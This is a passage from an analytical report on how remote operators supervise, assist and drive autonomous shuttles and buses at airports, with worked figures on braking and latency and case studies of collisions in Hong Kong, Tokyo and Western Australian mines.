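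If the coefficient of friction between the passenger and the seat is 0.3, an illustrative value, she starts to slide when the shuttle brakes harder than about 3 m/s². Braking at 5 m/s² from 7.1 mph would stop the shuttle in about 1 m, and she would slide about 70 cm relative to the seat, probably enough to leave it. At 2 m/s² she would stay in place, but the shuttle would need about 2.5 m to stop. The extra 1.5 m could matter if a child were in the road. For a slight steering deviation on a clear road, gentler braking would probably have been better.

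In May 2020, NHTSA approved EasyMile's plan to resume service with six corrective actions, according to Fox Business' *US agency lets self-driving shuttle resume carrying people*. The actions included a software update. Transport Topics reported in *NHTSA Lets Self-Driving Shuttle Resume Carrying People* that operators also had to install seat belts, stop passengers from standing and warn them about sudden stops. EasyMile relaxed the safety chain's rules within established limits, but Smart Columbus (2020) said the changes would not entirely prevent sudden stops.

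Seat belts are therefore a sensible precaution even on a slow shuttle, and they matter more on a faster one. For the same braking rate, the distance an unbelted passenger slides grows with the square of the speed. Zurich's buses can travel more than two and a half times as fast as the Columbus shuttle was going, and they no longer carry a safety driver who could help someone who falls.

### Errors that raise no alert

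When a vehicle gets stuck behind a truck, its system detects the problem and can call for help. A vehicle can also make a mistake that its system doesn't detect, in which case it keeps driving. In 2022, San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car that had no headlights on at night. The California hearing also covered driverless cars that drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires, and one that dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit. Tandon and colleagues include these cases in their study of stopping, although the more basic problem was that the cars kept moving.

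Making the software more cautious does not necessarily help. In the earlier example, the vehicle stopped when the software estimated the probability of a hazard to be above 0.1%. If the software estimates a 0.001% probability that a fallen wire is a hazard, the vehicle will still drive on after the developer lowers the threshold to 0.01%.

The vehicle's position has to be checked against something other than its own estimate. CAAS wants an airport's control centre to alert operators immediately when a vehicle leaves its route, which could reveal a navigation error that the vehicle's software has missed. It also recommends a daily inspection that includes the lamps. Other errors are found only when someone in the control room or beside the road notices them, so remote staff have good reason to watch vehicles that have not signalled for help.

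### What a 99.9% autonomy rate means

AviationPros does not give the basis for Tallinn's 99.9% autonomy rate. If it is a share of distance, a person drives about 1 km of the shuttles' weekly 1,000 km. If it is a share of driving time, and the shuttles average 15 km/h, a person takes over for about four minutes in 67 hours of driving a week. If it is a share of trips, and each trip is 1 km long, about one trip a week needs help.

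The distance version of the rate does not count interventions, and some could leave it unchanged. A stationary shuttle covers no distance, so a 20-minute wait for help would not lower the rate. Remote assistance might not lower it either, because the shuttle still drives itself.

The rate also leaves out how serious each intervention was. An intervention lasting five metres beside an aircraft may matter more than one lasting a kilometre on an empty service road. To judge the shuttles, an airport would need to know how often they stopped, where and for how long, and what the supervisor did each time. It would also need a record of errors that raised no alert, such as driving past a stop line, because the rate still counts that driving as autonomous.

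Similarly, the Linden shuttles in Columbus ran in automated mode for more than 70% of the time or distance (again, the basis is unclear), on a route that Smart Columbus' *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)* calls challenging. The drive in which a passenger fell to the floor presumably counted towards that share, because the shuttle was driving itself when it braked.

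## What remote operators can see and command

When a bus stops behind a truck and raises an alert, the remote operator relies on what the vehicle sends, usually live video, its position and speed, and fault messages, and sometimes the objects its software has detected. The operator may reply with a single permission to proceed, which leaves the software to avoid collisions, or with continuous steering commands, in which case the operator has to avoid them.

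*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) classifies remote work by where the operator's input enters the driving software, which it divides into three stages. The "sense" stage locates the vehicle, identifies nearby objects and predicts where they will move. The "plan" stage chooses a manoeuvre, such as waiting or overtaking, and then a path and a speed. In the "act" stage, a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

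### Monitoring, assistance and driving

In remote monitoring, almost all data flow from the vehicle to the control room. They include details as mundane as whether the doors are closed (Hans and Walter, 2025, *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*). The vehicle's software controls the wheels throughout.

Shi and colleagues don't count monitoring as a separate kind of remote work, because people monitor well only if they know what to look for and how to respond. In Zurich, for example, the cockpit staff can step in as well as watch, according to Moneycab's *Flughafen Zürich*. They can presumably assist or drive the buses remotely, since otherwise someone would have to walk out to every stuck bus.

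SAE standard J3016 defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of "information or advice" by a remote human to a vehicle operating without a driver, so that it can continue its trip. The operator's input feeds into the software's sensing or planning, and the software still steers and brakes.

Hans and Walter list four forms of assistance. In perception modification, the operator corrects what the software has detected, for example by marking a plastic bag as harmless. In collaborative path planning, the software typically offers several paths and the operator picks one. In waypoint guidance, the operator places points on a map or video image and the software connects them. In trajectory guidance, the operator sets the path and speed, and the vehicle follows them.

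In remote driving, the operator's input goes straight to the act stage. J3016 calls it remote driving even when the operator performs only part of the driving. The vehicle may still check the operator's commands and override any that would cause a collision, which engineers call shared control. Automatic emergency braking is one example.

The equipment on the desk does not show whether an operator is assisting a vehicle or driving it. Shi and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that has stopped because its software cannot classify a dark patch as an obstacle or a shadow. An operator with a steering wheel and pedals could respond by "driving" over the patch on the screen. This is assistance if the software takes the input only as a sign that the patch is harmless and then plans its own path, but it is driving if the operator's wheel movements steer the vehicle directly.

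Some commands fit neither definition well. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues use the term "remote intervention" for commands that override the software without replacing it as the driver. These include releasing a vehicle to start, ordering a safe stop, switching the automation off and sounding the horn. At an airport, the release is probably the most important, because it can set a stationary vehicle moving near people.

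### Different words in different rules

J3016 avoids the word "teleoperation" because authors use it inconsistently. Companies that sell remote driving often use it to mean only remote driving, while Shi and colleagues use it for all remote operation. A discussion paper that Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom submitted to a United Nations road safety body uses "remote management" for remote driving, monitoring and assistance. Some researchers use that phrase for tasks unrelated to driving, such as dispatching vehicles and talking to passengers.

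J3016 also allows a remote driver to sit inside the vehicle, as long as they are not in the driver's seat and do not use the built-in controls. Most other definitions, including the one in the British guide on remote operation, place the remote driver outside the vehicle.

German law defines a "technical supervisor" for Level 4 vehicles on public roads. This person assesses the situation when a vehicle sends a request for help, but generally does not have to watch it continuously. Shi and colleagues classify the role as remote assistance because, under the law, the vehicle always does the driving. A separate German ordinance permits remote driving for five years from December 2025.

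Singapore's wording is the least consistent. CAAS defines a remote operator as someone who provides remote assistance to the "AV operator", the person who manages the fleet, rather than to the vehicle. But a footnote says the remote operator issues commands to the vehicle, such as to proceed or stop. The guidance also requires the data recorder to log any time spent in "teleoperation mode" and expects contingency plans to include ways of taking over a vehicle remotely or in person. An airport that follows it could therefore have remote staff doing any of the three jobs, so it should ask its supplier where in the software the operator's commands go.

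### From the alert to the resumed trip

When a staff bus stops behind a catering truck on an airside service road, the alert should tell the operator which bus has stopped, where and why. The operator then opens the bus's camera feeds. The bus compresses the video for the radio link, and the control room's software decodes it and may combine the feeds into one wide view.

The operator then has to work out whether the truck's driver is about to return, whether anyone is standing behind the truck and whether traffic is coming the other way. If the road passes behind aircraft stands, the operator also has to check that no aircraft is about to push back. The rear camera shows whether there is a queue behind the bus, which would limit what the bus can do next.

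The operator can keep the bus waiting for another minute, ask someone to move the truck, let the bus pass or send a colleague out. Waiting is often the best choice if the truck driver is already walking back. Under German law, the vehicle may propose a manoeuvre, and the supervisor can approve it or suggest a different one. This saves the operator from drawing a path by hand, but it also makes it easy for a tired operator to approve a poor proposal.

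The next step is to check the command, because traffic keeps moving while the operator decides. In the earlier example, the bus needed about 135 m of empty road to pass a parked truck. If the operator looks at the oncoming lane and approves the manoeuvre five seconds later, a vehicle approaching at 35 km/h has come almost 50 m closer. A command to "pass when the lane is clear" is therefore safer than a command to "go now", because the bus can check the lane again just before it pulls out.

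Finally, the operator confirms the result, ideally by watching until the bus is back in its lane and driving normally. Shi and colleagues consider continuous monitoring optional while the bus stays within its operational design domain, but necessary when the operator has directed it somewhere it would not have gone on its own. The bus's software may be unable to avoid a collision there, so the operator has to watch for hazards.

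Before a vehicle can leave its stopped state after a minimal risk manoeuvre, German rules require the technical supervisor to investigate and document what triggered the manoeuvre and whether it was necessary. This takes time, but it would give an airport a record of stops, which published autonomy rates don't provide. CAAS also wants the recorder to store intervention commands along with the network delay and available bandwidth. After a collision, investigators could then work out roughly how old the operator's picture was when the command was given.

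### What the operator misses

A safety driver on board can turn their head, hear an engine start and feel the bus roll over something. A remote operator loses most of this information. Distance makes it harder to maintain what researchers call situation awareness, or knowing what is around the vehicle, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

Remote operators lose the peripheral vision they would have on board the bus. Cameras may cover the full circle around it, but the operator sees that view on several screens and has to choose which to look at. A person on the bus would notice a tractor moving at the edge of their view without looking for it, but a remote operator may miss it because it is a small shape in a window they have not looked at for ten seconds.

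Video also shows less detail than the eye can see. A camera whose picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 120 degrees provides 16 pixels per degree, while someone with normal eyesight can distinguish about 60 details per degree. On that camera, a person half a metre wide and 30 m away is about 15 pixels across, which is enough to recognise. Thin objects are common on an apron, and a hose 2 cm thick lying 10 m ahead would be less than two pixels thick, so compression could easily erase it. These figures are illustrative, and a camera with a narrower field of view would show more detail.

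Sound carries warnings that cameras may miss, such as a siren behind the bus or an engine spooling up on the next stand. Microphones could relay some of these sounds, although a jet engine may drown out everything else. Remote operators also can't feel the vehicle move, which is a subtler loss. Someone on board feels hard braking or a bump at once, while a remote operator may notice only that the speed reading has dropped.

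Operators' understanding of local conditions comes partly from experience. Zurich's former safety drivers already know the route, but from the remote cockpit they cannot easily tell what has changed that day, such as a trench a contractor has just dug round the corner. Someone on the bus could lean out and ask, while a remote operator needs a loudspeaker, a radio or a phone number to reach people on site.

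Operators also need time to understand a scene, which limits how soon they can take over. If an operator needs ten seconds to work out what is happening, a bus at 30 km/h travels 83 m before they are ready. A Level 4 vehicle therefore has to reach a safe stop on its own before it relies on help. An operator who has been watching the bus already knows some of the context and should need less time, though attention fades over a long shift.

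Ten seconds is only an assumption, and operators of airport shuttles have not published how long their staff need. Research on the operator's side, cited by Shi and colleagues, includes estimates of remote assistants' mental workload from eye movements, skin conductance and heart activity, and an augmented display intended to help assistants perceive other road users in bad weather. High workload is a useful warning sign, but an operator who feels comfortable can still have misunderstood the scene.

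CAAS requires remote operators to pass a practical test in a controlled environment that closely resembles the real operation. The test covers hazard perception, handovers, emergencies, unexpected vehicle behaviour, and the ability to maintain concentration and situation awareness. The guidance gives no time limit or error rate for these skills. Assessors therefore have to judge whether an operator has "comprehensive situational awareness", so two airports could set quite different standards.

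Tests of the control room also include failures of the vehicle's cameras and of the control room's own functions, to show whether an operator notices missing information. A black screen is obvious, but a frozen picture of an empty road looks much like a live one. A running clock on the image would help the operator tell the difference.

### Whether a vehicle may refuse a command

An operator with incomplete information will sometimes send a bad command. The main design choice is whether the vehicle then carries it out. CAAS says a vehicle should execute a remote command only if it has assessed the command as safe. German law similarly requires a vehicle under a technical supervisor to verify each manoeuvre, and allows it to refuse or to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if the requested manoeuvre could put someone at risk.

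This rule means that a collision requires two mistakes. If an operator tells a bus to proceed without noticing a mechanic crouching in front of it, the bus's lidar may still detect her and keep the brakes on. Refusing unsafe commands also limits the damage an intruder could do after breaking into the control room's computers. In Singapore, the trials a vehicle undergoes before it can operate without a safety driver include unsafe commands from the control room, where relevant.

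The rule works badly when the vehicle detects a false obstacle. Suppose a bus has stopped for a cloud of steam that its lidar registers as solid. The operator can see that the road is clear and tells the bus to proceed, but the software still detects an obstacle and keeps the bus stopped. Unless the operator can override the software, the bus stays there until the steam clears or somebody walks out to it.

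An override lets the operator's judgement replace the sensor reading, and perception modification often works this way. Shi and colleagues warn that such an input can make a vehicle ignore an object it had correctly detected, which makes it less able to avoid a collision.

The value of an override depends on how often operators mistakenly clear real hazards. Imagine 1,000 stops, of which 100 are for real hazards and 900 are for false ones. An operator clears all 900 false hazards and mistakenly clears one real one. One in 901 cleared objects is then real, or about 0.11%. In the earlier example, where a collision was 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the vehicle should stay put whenever the chance of a real hazard exceeds about 0.1%. The operator's 0.11% is just over that limit, even though the operator recognized 99 of the 100 real hazards. If the operator mistakenly clears five real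 hazards, the share rises to about 0.55%, well over the limit.

The case for an override is stronger when the alternative is sending a colleague across the airport, which is more disruptive than a brief stop, especially if the bus is blocking a fire route. The risk of hitting a person, which is far worse than hitting a cone, counts against an override. Low sun or heavy rain that confuses the vehicle's cameras will also spoil the operator's video, so the operator is most likely to be wrong in some of the cases where the software most needs help.

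A limited override is probably the best compromise. The operator could clear one marked object for one pass, and the vehicle could creep past it at walking pace while still reacting to everything else. Shi and colleagues mention limiting a vehicle's speed according to how close it is to surrounding objects, and the vehicle in the earlier example needed only 1.2 m to stop from 5 km/h. If the video is too poor to tell a shadow from a person, the operator should not have an override and should send someone to look.

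Stop commands need different treatment from other commands, because the operator may have noticed a hazard that the software has missed, such as a fallen wire. CAAS gives stopping as an example of a command that the vehicle should assess before executing. This makes sense on a taxiway crossing, where a bus should clear the crossing before it halts, but software that has missed the wire could reject the command. CAAS separately requires that the remote operator be able to deactivate autonomous mode at any time. The operator can therefore stop the vehicle even if it rejects the command, provided that deactivation brings it to a controlled stop.

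### Delay and lost connections

Latency has two parts: the time the picture takes to reach the operator and the time a command takes to reach the vehicle. During a total delay of τ seconds, a vehicle moving at speed v travels

d = vτ

before the operator's response can have any effect, even if the operator reacts instantly.

| Speed | 100 ms delay | 300 ms delay | 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 0.14 m | 0.42 m | 1.4 m |
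| 15 km/h | 0.42 m | 1.25 m | 4.2 m |
| 30 km/h | 0.83 m | 2.5 m | 8.3 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.1 m | 3.3 m | 11.1 m |

For braking, the operator's reaction time matters more than a 300 ms delay. If a remote driver takes one second to react, and the vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² as in the earlier examples, it stops in about 45 m from 40 km/h. It travels 3.3 m of this during the delay and 11 m during the reaction. From 15 km/h, it stops in just under 10 m.

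Delay affects steering more, because the driver has to correct it continuously. A vehicle pointing three degrees away from its lane drifts about 17 cm sideways in 300 ms at 40 km/h, and about 7 cm at 15 km/h. The remote driver starts the correction late and sees the result late, so they may keep turning the wheel after the vehicle has straightened. The vehicle then swings too far the other way, and the driver has to correct again. People can partly learn to anticipate a steady delay, but a varying one is harder because the same movement of the wheel seems to take effect sooner or later each time.

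Remote assistance avoids this problem because the loop of seeing, steering and correcting stays inside the vehicle. If a command to proceed reaches a stationary bus 300 ms late, the bus leaves 300 ms late. The larger danger is that the scene has changed while the operator was thinking. The vehicle can guard against this by checking again before it moves, or by rejecting a command based on a picture more than a few seconds old. To measure the picture's age, the clocks in the vehicle and the control room must be synchronised, which Shi and colleagues list among the possible functions of an onboard safety unit.

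If the link fails completely, a remotely driven vehicle immediately loses its driver, while a bus that drives itself within its operational design domain can usually carry on or pull over safely. The self-driving bus needs the control room only when something else goes wrong.

One common way to detect a lost connection is to send the vehicle a short message at regular intervals and have it brake when none arrives for a set time. With a limit of half a second, the vehicle travels 5.6 m at 40 km/h before it starts to brake, and 2.1 m at 15 km/h. A shorter limit reduces that distance, but the vehicle then brakes for every brief gap in coverage, and passengers without seat belts may fall to the floor, as one did in Columbus.

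Brettin and colleagues argue that a vehicle that stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop somewhere safe. They point out that J3016 does not directly address remote operation outside the operational design domain, where losing the link is most dangerous. On an airport's mapped service road, the danger may be brief because the bus might be only a few metres from its usual path. Losing the link is a much bigger problem for a vehicle with no automated driving.

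### Why anyone would drive remotely

Remote driving still has advantages over remote assistance, according to Hans and Walter, who compare the two for a Level 4 truck that travels between depots, mostly on motorways. A remote driver can take over while the truck is moving, if the handover is planned ahead of a difficult stretch, and can cover any distance without lane markings. Remote assistance normally begins after the truck has stopped, which can be dangerous on a motorway. They therefore expect remote driving to cope better with road works. They expect assistance to work better on weak networks, because it should need less bandwidth and tolerate more delay.

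These are reasoned expectations rather than measurements, and Hans works at Vay, a company that develops remote driving. The case for remote driving is also weaker at an airport. A bus travelling at 30 km/h can stop on most service roads without much danger, its route is only a few kilometres long, and the airport can tell the supplier about road works in advance. Hans and Walter themselves think assistance is generally enough for predictable stops such as toll stations, where the main difficulty is following instructions from staff. A closed gate at an airport is similar.

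Remote driving is most useful at an airport for a vehicle whose sensors or software have failed. Such a vehicle cannot plan a path even with advice, but if its cameras still work, an operator might be able to drive it slowly out of the way. At 5 km/h, it travels only 42 cm during a 300 ms delay. The operator would have to rely on video alone, so someone standing beside the vehicle would be a good second check.

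### Düsseldorf's trial of remote driving

Düsseldorf Airport tried remote driving as a passenger service in the summer of 2026. According to heise online's *Pilot project with remote-controlled shuttle buses starts in May in Düsseldorf*, two shuttles ran between the airport railway station and the terminals along about 2.5 km of public road. The route was landside, so the drivers dealt with ordinary traffic without the protection of airside rules.

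MIRA, a subsidiary of the arms and vehicle manufacturer Rheinmetall, supplied the technology, and the local transport company Rheinbahn was a partner. In March, Rheinmetall (2026) said that certified remote drivers would drive the shuttles from a control centre, starting in May. But the service began on 13 July and was due to run until 28 August, according to Rheinmetall's *Teleoperated shuttles begin real-world testing* (2026). Passengers rode free on weekdays, for two hours in the morning and two in the afternoon.

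In *Meilenstein-Projekt am Düsseldorfer Flughafen*, von Dewitz describes a remote driver who used several monitors and a mobile phone network connection. Once one shuttle reached its destination, the driver was to switch to the other. A remote driver can therefore save the time an onboard driver spends waiting, but each moving shuttle still needs a driver's full attention.

Each Düsseldorf shuttle also carried a safety driver who could take control at any time. MIRA's chief executive, Win Neidlinger, told von Dewitz that the permit dated from older rules that required a safety driver. The rules changed at the end of 2025, so later projects could in theory run without one, but the partners kept theirs for this trial. Two people were therefore available to drive one moving shuttle, which is sensible for a test but does not yet ease the driver shortage, as the project aims to do.

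The partners set out to evaluate operational safety, system stability and cost, as well as how well the service fitted into existing traffic and control structures and whether passengers accepted it. They do not appear to have published any results by early October 2026. The most useful figures would be how often the safety driver intervened, how often the connection dropped and how much the delay varied along the route.

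Even with those figures, the trial would be too small to estimate how often a remotely driven shuttle would crash. Its timetable allowed about 140 hours of service over 35 weekdays, with a departure roughly every 30 to 40 minutes, or 210 to 280 departures in total. If each was a round trip of 5 km, the shuttles covered at most about 1,400 km, which Tallinn's fleet drives in about ten days. That is enough to learn whether passengers accept a remote driver and where the mobile signal is weak.

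Düsseldorf Airport's chief executive, Lars Redeligx, also sees potential for remote driving in apron logistics. Traffic would be slower there, and the mobile signal might be better if the airport ran its own network. But remote drivers would have to watch for aircraft, hoses and jet blast through cameras, and the summer's route tested none of these.

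## What collisions on closed sites have shown

Driverless staff buses at Hong Kong International Airport were involved in two collisions in the summer of 2025. In June, two buses touched at a junction after the software in one misjudged a pause by the other. In August, a bus stopped correctly for an obstacle, then hit it because an officer in the control centre told the bus to resume. All the buses were empty, and nobody was injured.

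Similar accidents have happened on other closed sites, including the athletes' village at the Tokyo Paralympics and several Australian mines. Most happened because two vehicles responded wrongly to each other, a person overrode a correct stop, or people nearby did not know what a vehicle was about to do. A remote operator could do little to prevent the first kind but can cause either of the others.

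### Two buses at a T-junction

On Sunday 22 June 2025, shortly after 4 pm, two empty staff buses reached a T-junction in the airport's restricted area at the same time, one on the main road and one on the side road. According to The Standard, the bus on the main road paused for more than three seconds. The other bus's software predicted that it would stay there, so the other bus drove forward. Both buses braked and nearly stopped, 0.3 seconds apart, but they still touched at 2.2 km/h. One hit the other's right side, according to TVB News' *Airport driverless bus service suspended after collision* (2025). The damage was superficial, and neither bus needed new parts.

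Steven Yiu of the airport authority said that the safety systems had worked properly and that the junction algorithms needed improvement. He was probably right that the fault lay in the algorithms. The automatic braking made the collision very gentle but came slightly too late to prevent it. At 2.2 km/h a bus covers about 18 cm in 0.3 seconds, so a small extra margin might have been enough.

The software misjudged whether a stationary vehicle ahead was parked or about to move, which is a common mistake in driving. Software can treat a vehicle as parked once it has been still for a set number of seconds. If that limit is short, the bus will sometimes pull out in front of a vehicle that has only paused, while a longer limit makes it wait behind every parked truck. A human driver would also look for other signs, such as a person at the wheel looking left and right, but an empty driverless bus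 gives none.

Hong Kong's rule that airside drivers must give way to autonomous vehicles doesn't determine which vehicle goes first when both are autonomous. Early reports cited by The Standard suggested that one bus had failed to stop for another with the right of way. If the bus on the main road had priority, it is unclear why it paused. It may have detected the other bus and slowed down as a precaution, in which case both buses were responding cautiously to each other and neither could predict which would go first.

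The authority planned to change the software so that buses would approach junctions more slowly, allow more time for braking and communicate better with each other. The first two changes create a margin for error. At 2.2 km/h, a bus travels about 30 cm in an extra half-second of braking time, more than the 18 cm above. Better communication addresses the cause more directly, because a bus that receives a message that another is about to move does not have to infer this from a three-second pause. But this works only between vehicles that carry the equipment, so the bus still has to infer the movements of a baggage train with a human driver.

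A remote operator could have prevented the collision by ordering one bus to wait, but only if they had been watching that junction and realised within a few seconds that both buses were about to move. No published account mentions an alert before the collision, and a three-second pause at a junction is too ordinary to justify one. An operator who needed ten seconds to understand the scene, the figure assumed in the last section, would have been too late. Changing the software therefore made sense.

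### The restart and the workers' concerns

The authority suspended all its driverless buses after the collision and asked the company behind the technology for a detailed report. Its first statement said only that the buses had collided on a "more complicated road section" at less than 5 km/h, according to RTHK's *Autonomous bus runs partially resume after collision* (2025). Some of the buses were running again by Monday evening, about a day later.

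The Standard reported that Route 1 was back in service while the software changes were still one to two weeks from completion, so it presumably ran for a while with the old software. That would be reasonable if Route 1 had no junction where two driverless buses could meet in the same way, but the authority did not say whether it had one. Routes 2 and 3 were to follow over two to four weeks, after tests. The announced changes covered only the buses. UISEE also supplied the airport's driverless tractors, and it is unclear whether these used the same logic at junctions.

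The lawmaker Gary Zhang Xinyu said the collision happened on a newly planned route, where testing had begun about six months earlier. If so, the buses' two years of service on other routes had not exposed the problem.

Li Wing-foo, chairman of a union for civil aviation staff, told TVB News that employees were worried about the safety of the driverless vehicles, and that the system should be modified to help organise the vehicles' movements. The authority does not appear to have answered the union directly. In public statements, it stressed that the safety systems had worked, the speed was very low and nobody was hurt. But its plan for better communication between buses is close to what Li asked for.

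The workers' concern is reasonable even though the collision was trivial. They walk and drive near these vehicles every day, and a collision at 2.2 km/h that scratches a bus could knock a person over. Hong Kong's government also took the collision seriously enough to order an in-depth investigation, according to Chiu (2025) in *CE*.

Tsang Kim-fung, a spokesman for the electronics division of the Hong Kong Institution of Engineers, told RTHK that the authority should recalibrate the sensors, run controlled tests and have a third party certify the buses. He also recommended updating the training of remote operators. Nobody had blamed an operator for the June collision, but an operator's mistake caused the next one two months later.

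### A correct stop and a mistaken order

On Tuesday 19 August 2025, at around 3 pm, an empty driverless bus hit an aircraft tow tractor on the apron at Hong Kong airport, as Mok reports in *Driverless shuttle bus hits tow tractor in second Hong Kong airport collision*. The tractor stood on its designated parking stand, but its rear end stuck out into the bus's lane.

The bus's sensors detected the tractor, and the bus stopped because passing would have meant crossing into the opposite lane. Following protocol, it alerted the Integrated Airport Centre, the airport's control centre, and waited for a person to intervene. A duty officer mistakenly told it to resume, and the bus drove into the back of the tractor. The authority called the collision minor.

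The driving software therefore worked as intended until the officer replied. The officer also had time to reply, because both the bus and the tractor were stationary. Delay on the data link hardly mattered, since a picture half a second old would have shown the tractor in the same place.

The authority has not explained what it meant by "mistakenly", and the remedy depends on the kind of mistake. The officer may have missed the tractor's rear end on the screen, in which case better cameras or a marker around the detected object would help. Or the officer may have seen the tractor and believed that "resume" would make the bus steer round it. The bus had stopped because it would not enter the opposite lane without help, so an officer could easily read the alert as a request for permission to pass. But the command may have made the bus continue along its stored path, which led into the tractor.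 In that case, the remedy would be to provide two separate commands, such as "continue in lane" and "pass using the other lane", and to show the planned path on the screen before the officer confirms.

It is also unclear why the bus carried out the officer's command. Its sensors had already detected the obstacle, so a bus that checks commands for safety, as Singapore's guidance recommends, should have stayed where it was. Either the command overrode the obstacle detection, or the bus's software wrongly calculated that there was room to pass. An investigation that blamed only the officer would miss this problem, which matters because another officer will eventually make a similar mistake.

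An operator who watches the bus after giving the order has a second chance to stop it. Suppose the bus pulls away at 1 m/s² and the operator's stop command takes effect 1.3 seconds later (one second of reaction time plus 0.3 seconds of delay). By then the bus has covered 0.85 m and reached 1.3 m/s. Braking at 2 m/s² takes another 0.42 m, so it stops after about 1.3 m. The operator can therefore prevent a collision if the bus started 2 m from the tractor, but not if it started 1 m away. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that having vehicles stop a few metres short of an obstacle, where there is room, would be a simple precaution.

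After the June collision, the authority gave a list of software fixes and a timetable. It does not appear to have said publicly what it changed after the August collision, which is more relevant to remote supervision. The airport would have to consider the officer's training, the wording of the alert, the camera view and the limits on the command.

The collisions did not stop the airport's plans for public roads. On 30 October 2025, about ten weeks after the second collision, the authority received a conditional pilot licence for the Airportcity Link, valid for five years from November, according to the Transport Department's *自動駕駛車輛測試及先導使用 改變效力公告（1／2026）* (2026).

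### The restart in the Paralympic village

Four years earlier, a person restarting a stopped vehicle contributed to a more serious accident. Toyota's e-Palette, a self-driving shuttle with an operator on board, carried people around the athletes' village at the Tokyo Paralympics. The village was a closed site with no traffic signals at its junctions. On 26 August 2021, an e-Palette hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo athlete who was walking alone.

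Toyota (2021) published its analysis four days later. The shuttle was turning right when it detected a person in the junction and stopped. The operator checked that conditions were safe and restarted it. As it moved off, the operator looked round the junction and began to slow it by hand. The sensors then detected a pedestrian walking towards the junction and applied the automatic brakes, and the operator pressed the emergency brake. The shuttle hit Kitazono before it stopped.

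The shuttle probably first stopped for someone other than Kitazono. Tokyo police said it had stopped for a security guard near the junction, according to carsales, an Australian motoring site that cites The Japan Times. The accident therefore differs from the one in Hong Kong in August, where the officer cleared the bus to drive while the obstacle was still there. The Tokyo operator may have been right that the way was clear, but a few seconds later someone else was walking into the shuttle's path.

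A remote operator would probably not have prevented the collision either. The onboard operator failed to do so despite seeing the junction directly, whereas a remote operator would have relied on cameras and a data link that delayed the brakes. A remote operator's one possible advantage is an all-round view, which might have shown Kitazono approaching from outside what the onboard operator could see. Toyota's shuttle did detect Kitazono, but too late. The better safeguard is for the vehicle to check its surroundings again as it pulls away and to move slowly until it has cleared the junction.

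The Toyota vehicle was also moving at only around one or two kilometres an hour, Toyota's chief executive Akio Toyoda said in a video quoted by The Drive. That is no faster than the two buses in Hong Kong. Kitazono still had cuts and bruises and had to withdraw from his event, according to Insurance Journal's *Toyota to Restart Paralympic Village Driverless Vehicles Following Accident* (2021). Low speed protects people less than one would expect from the impact energy, because much of the harm can come from the fall. A visually impaired person may also have no warning and no chance to brace.

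Toyota put only part of the blame on the operator. The junction had only two guides, too few to follow pedestrians and vehicles moving in several directions, and they had no adequate way to coordinate with the operators. Toyota concluded that a junction without signals could be safe only if pedestrians, operators and guides worked together.

When the shuttles returned to service on 31 August, operators controlled acceleration, braking and stopping by hand, and each shuttle carried more crew. The number of guides at junctions rose from six to more than 20, with separate groups for vehicles and pedestrians, and Toyota turned up the shuttles' warning sound. These measures were sensible for an event with only days left to run, but an airport that adopted them permanently would give up most of the savings it wants from driverless buses. Hong Kong could respond to its June collision by changing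 the software, partly because that collision involved only two driverless vehicles and no people on foot.

### People who did not know what a truck would do

Open-pit mines in Western Australia have used driverless haul trucks for years, and the state's regulators publish accident reports that describe causes in much more detail than airports do. The trucks are far larger and faster than airport buses, so the consequences are not comparable. But the mistakes concern what people knew about a vehicle's next move, and airport staff could make the same ones.

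WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a collision between a driverless truck and a water cart driven by a person. During a night shift, a control room operator directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop to get into position under an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but no sign or marking showed it on the ground. The water cart was coming the other way, and its driver realised too late that the truck was turning across the cart's path. The driver had minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

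The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not respond in time. The cart had a display meant to show the truck's path, but the cart's driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. WorkSafe WA also blamed the mine's procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system.

The control room operator therefore helped cause this collision by giving a command that was valid in the software. Once the truck began to turn, an operator could have done little. If both vehicles were doing 40 km/h, they were approaching each other at 22 m/s and would have closed a 100 m gap in about four and a half seconds. The collision had to be prevented before the turn, by marking the intersection or telling the cart's driver about it over the radio.

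An airport bus on a fixed route is easier to predict because baggage drivers see it pass the same stands every day and learn where it turns. But they may then stop checking, so a diversion round a closed lane could surprise them. An airport should tell its drivers about a new path before the control room releases it, even if the bus can drive it well.

The second case concerns people who approach a stopped vehicle, as airport staff must when remote help fails. In 2021, the Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety (DMIRS), then the state's mine safety regulator, described a near miss in which two driverless trucks drove off while workers were about to board them (*Significant Incident Report No. 286*).

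The incident began when a trailer carrying wireless equipment failed and reduced the mine's network coverage. Two driverless trucks stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the system kept a protective zone, or "safety bubble", around each of those vehicles. Both trucks were still connected, but staff believed that the trucks had lost their connection and could not resume driving by themselves, so the mine sent two workers to recover them by hand.

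As instructed, staff then switched off the vehicles in the area. When they switched off the last one that had lost contact, they also removed its safety bubble, which was all that still kept the trucks stopped. The trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One worker got into the cab of one truck and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

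The trucks were in "exception mode", a temporary hold that ended once its cause was gone. They were safe to approach only in a suspended mode. Lights on each truck showed its mode, but the workers did not look at them. DMIRS thought earlier network problems might have made the workers less alert to the danger. The trucks' sensors also failed to detect a person about to climb aboard.

Staff had ample time to prevent this by suspending both trucks before anyone walked up to them. Instead, they deactivated the nearby vehicles, which set the trucks moving. DMIRS listed staff's ability to override critical safety controls as one of the contributory causes. It told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states easy to recognise.

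The same thing could happen at an airport. Suppose a bus stops behind a catering truck, and a worker walks over to look at the bus. If the catering driver moves the truck, the bus may drive off just as the worker steps in front of it. The mode display called for in Singapore's guidance might not be enough, because the mine's trucks had lights showing their mode and the workers overlooked them. A safer rule is that nobody approaches a stopped bus until the control room has locked it in place and confirmed this by radio, and that only the person beside the bus can ask for its release.

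### Accidents with other causes

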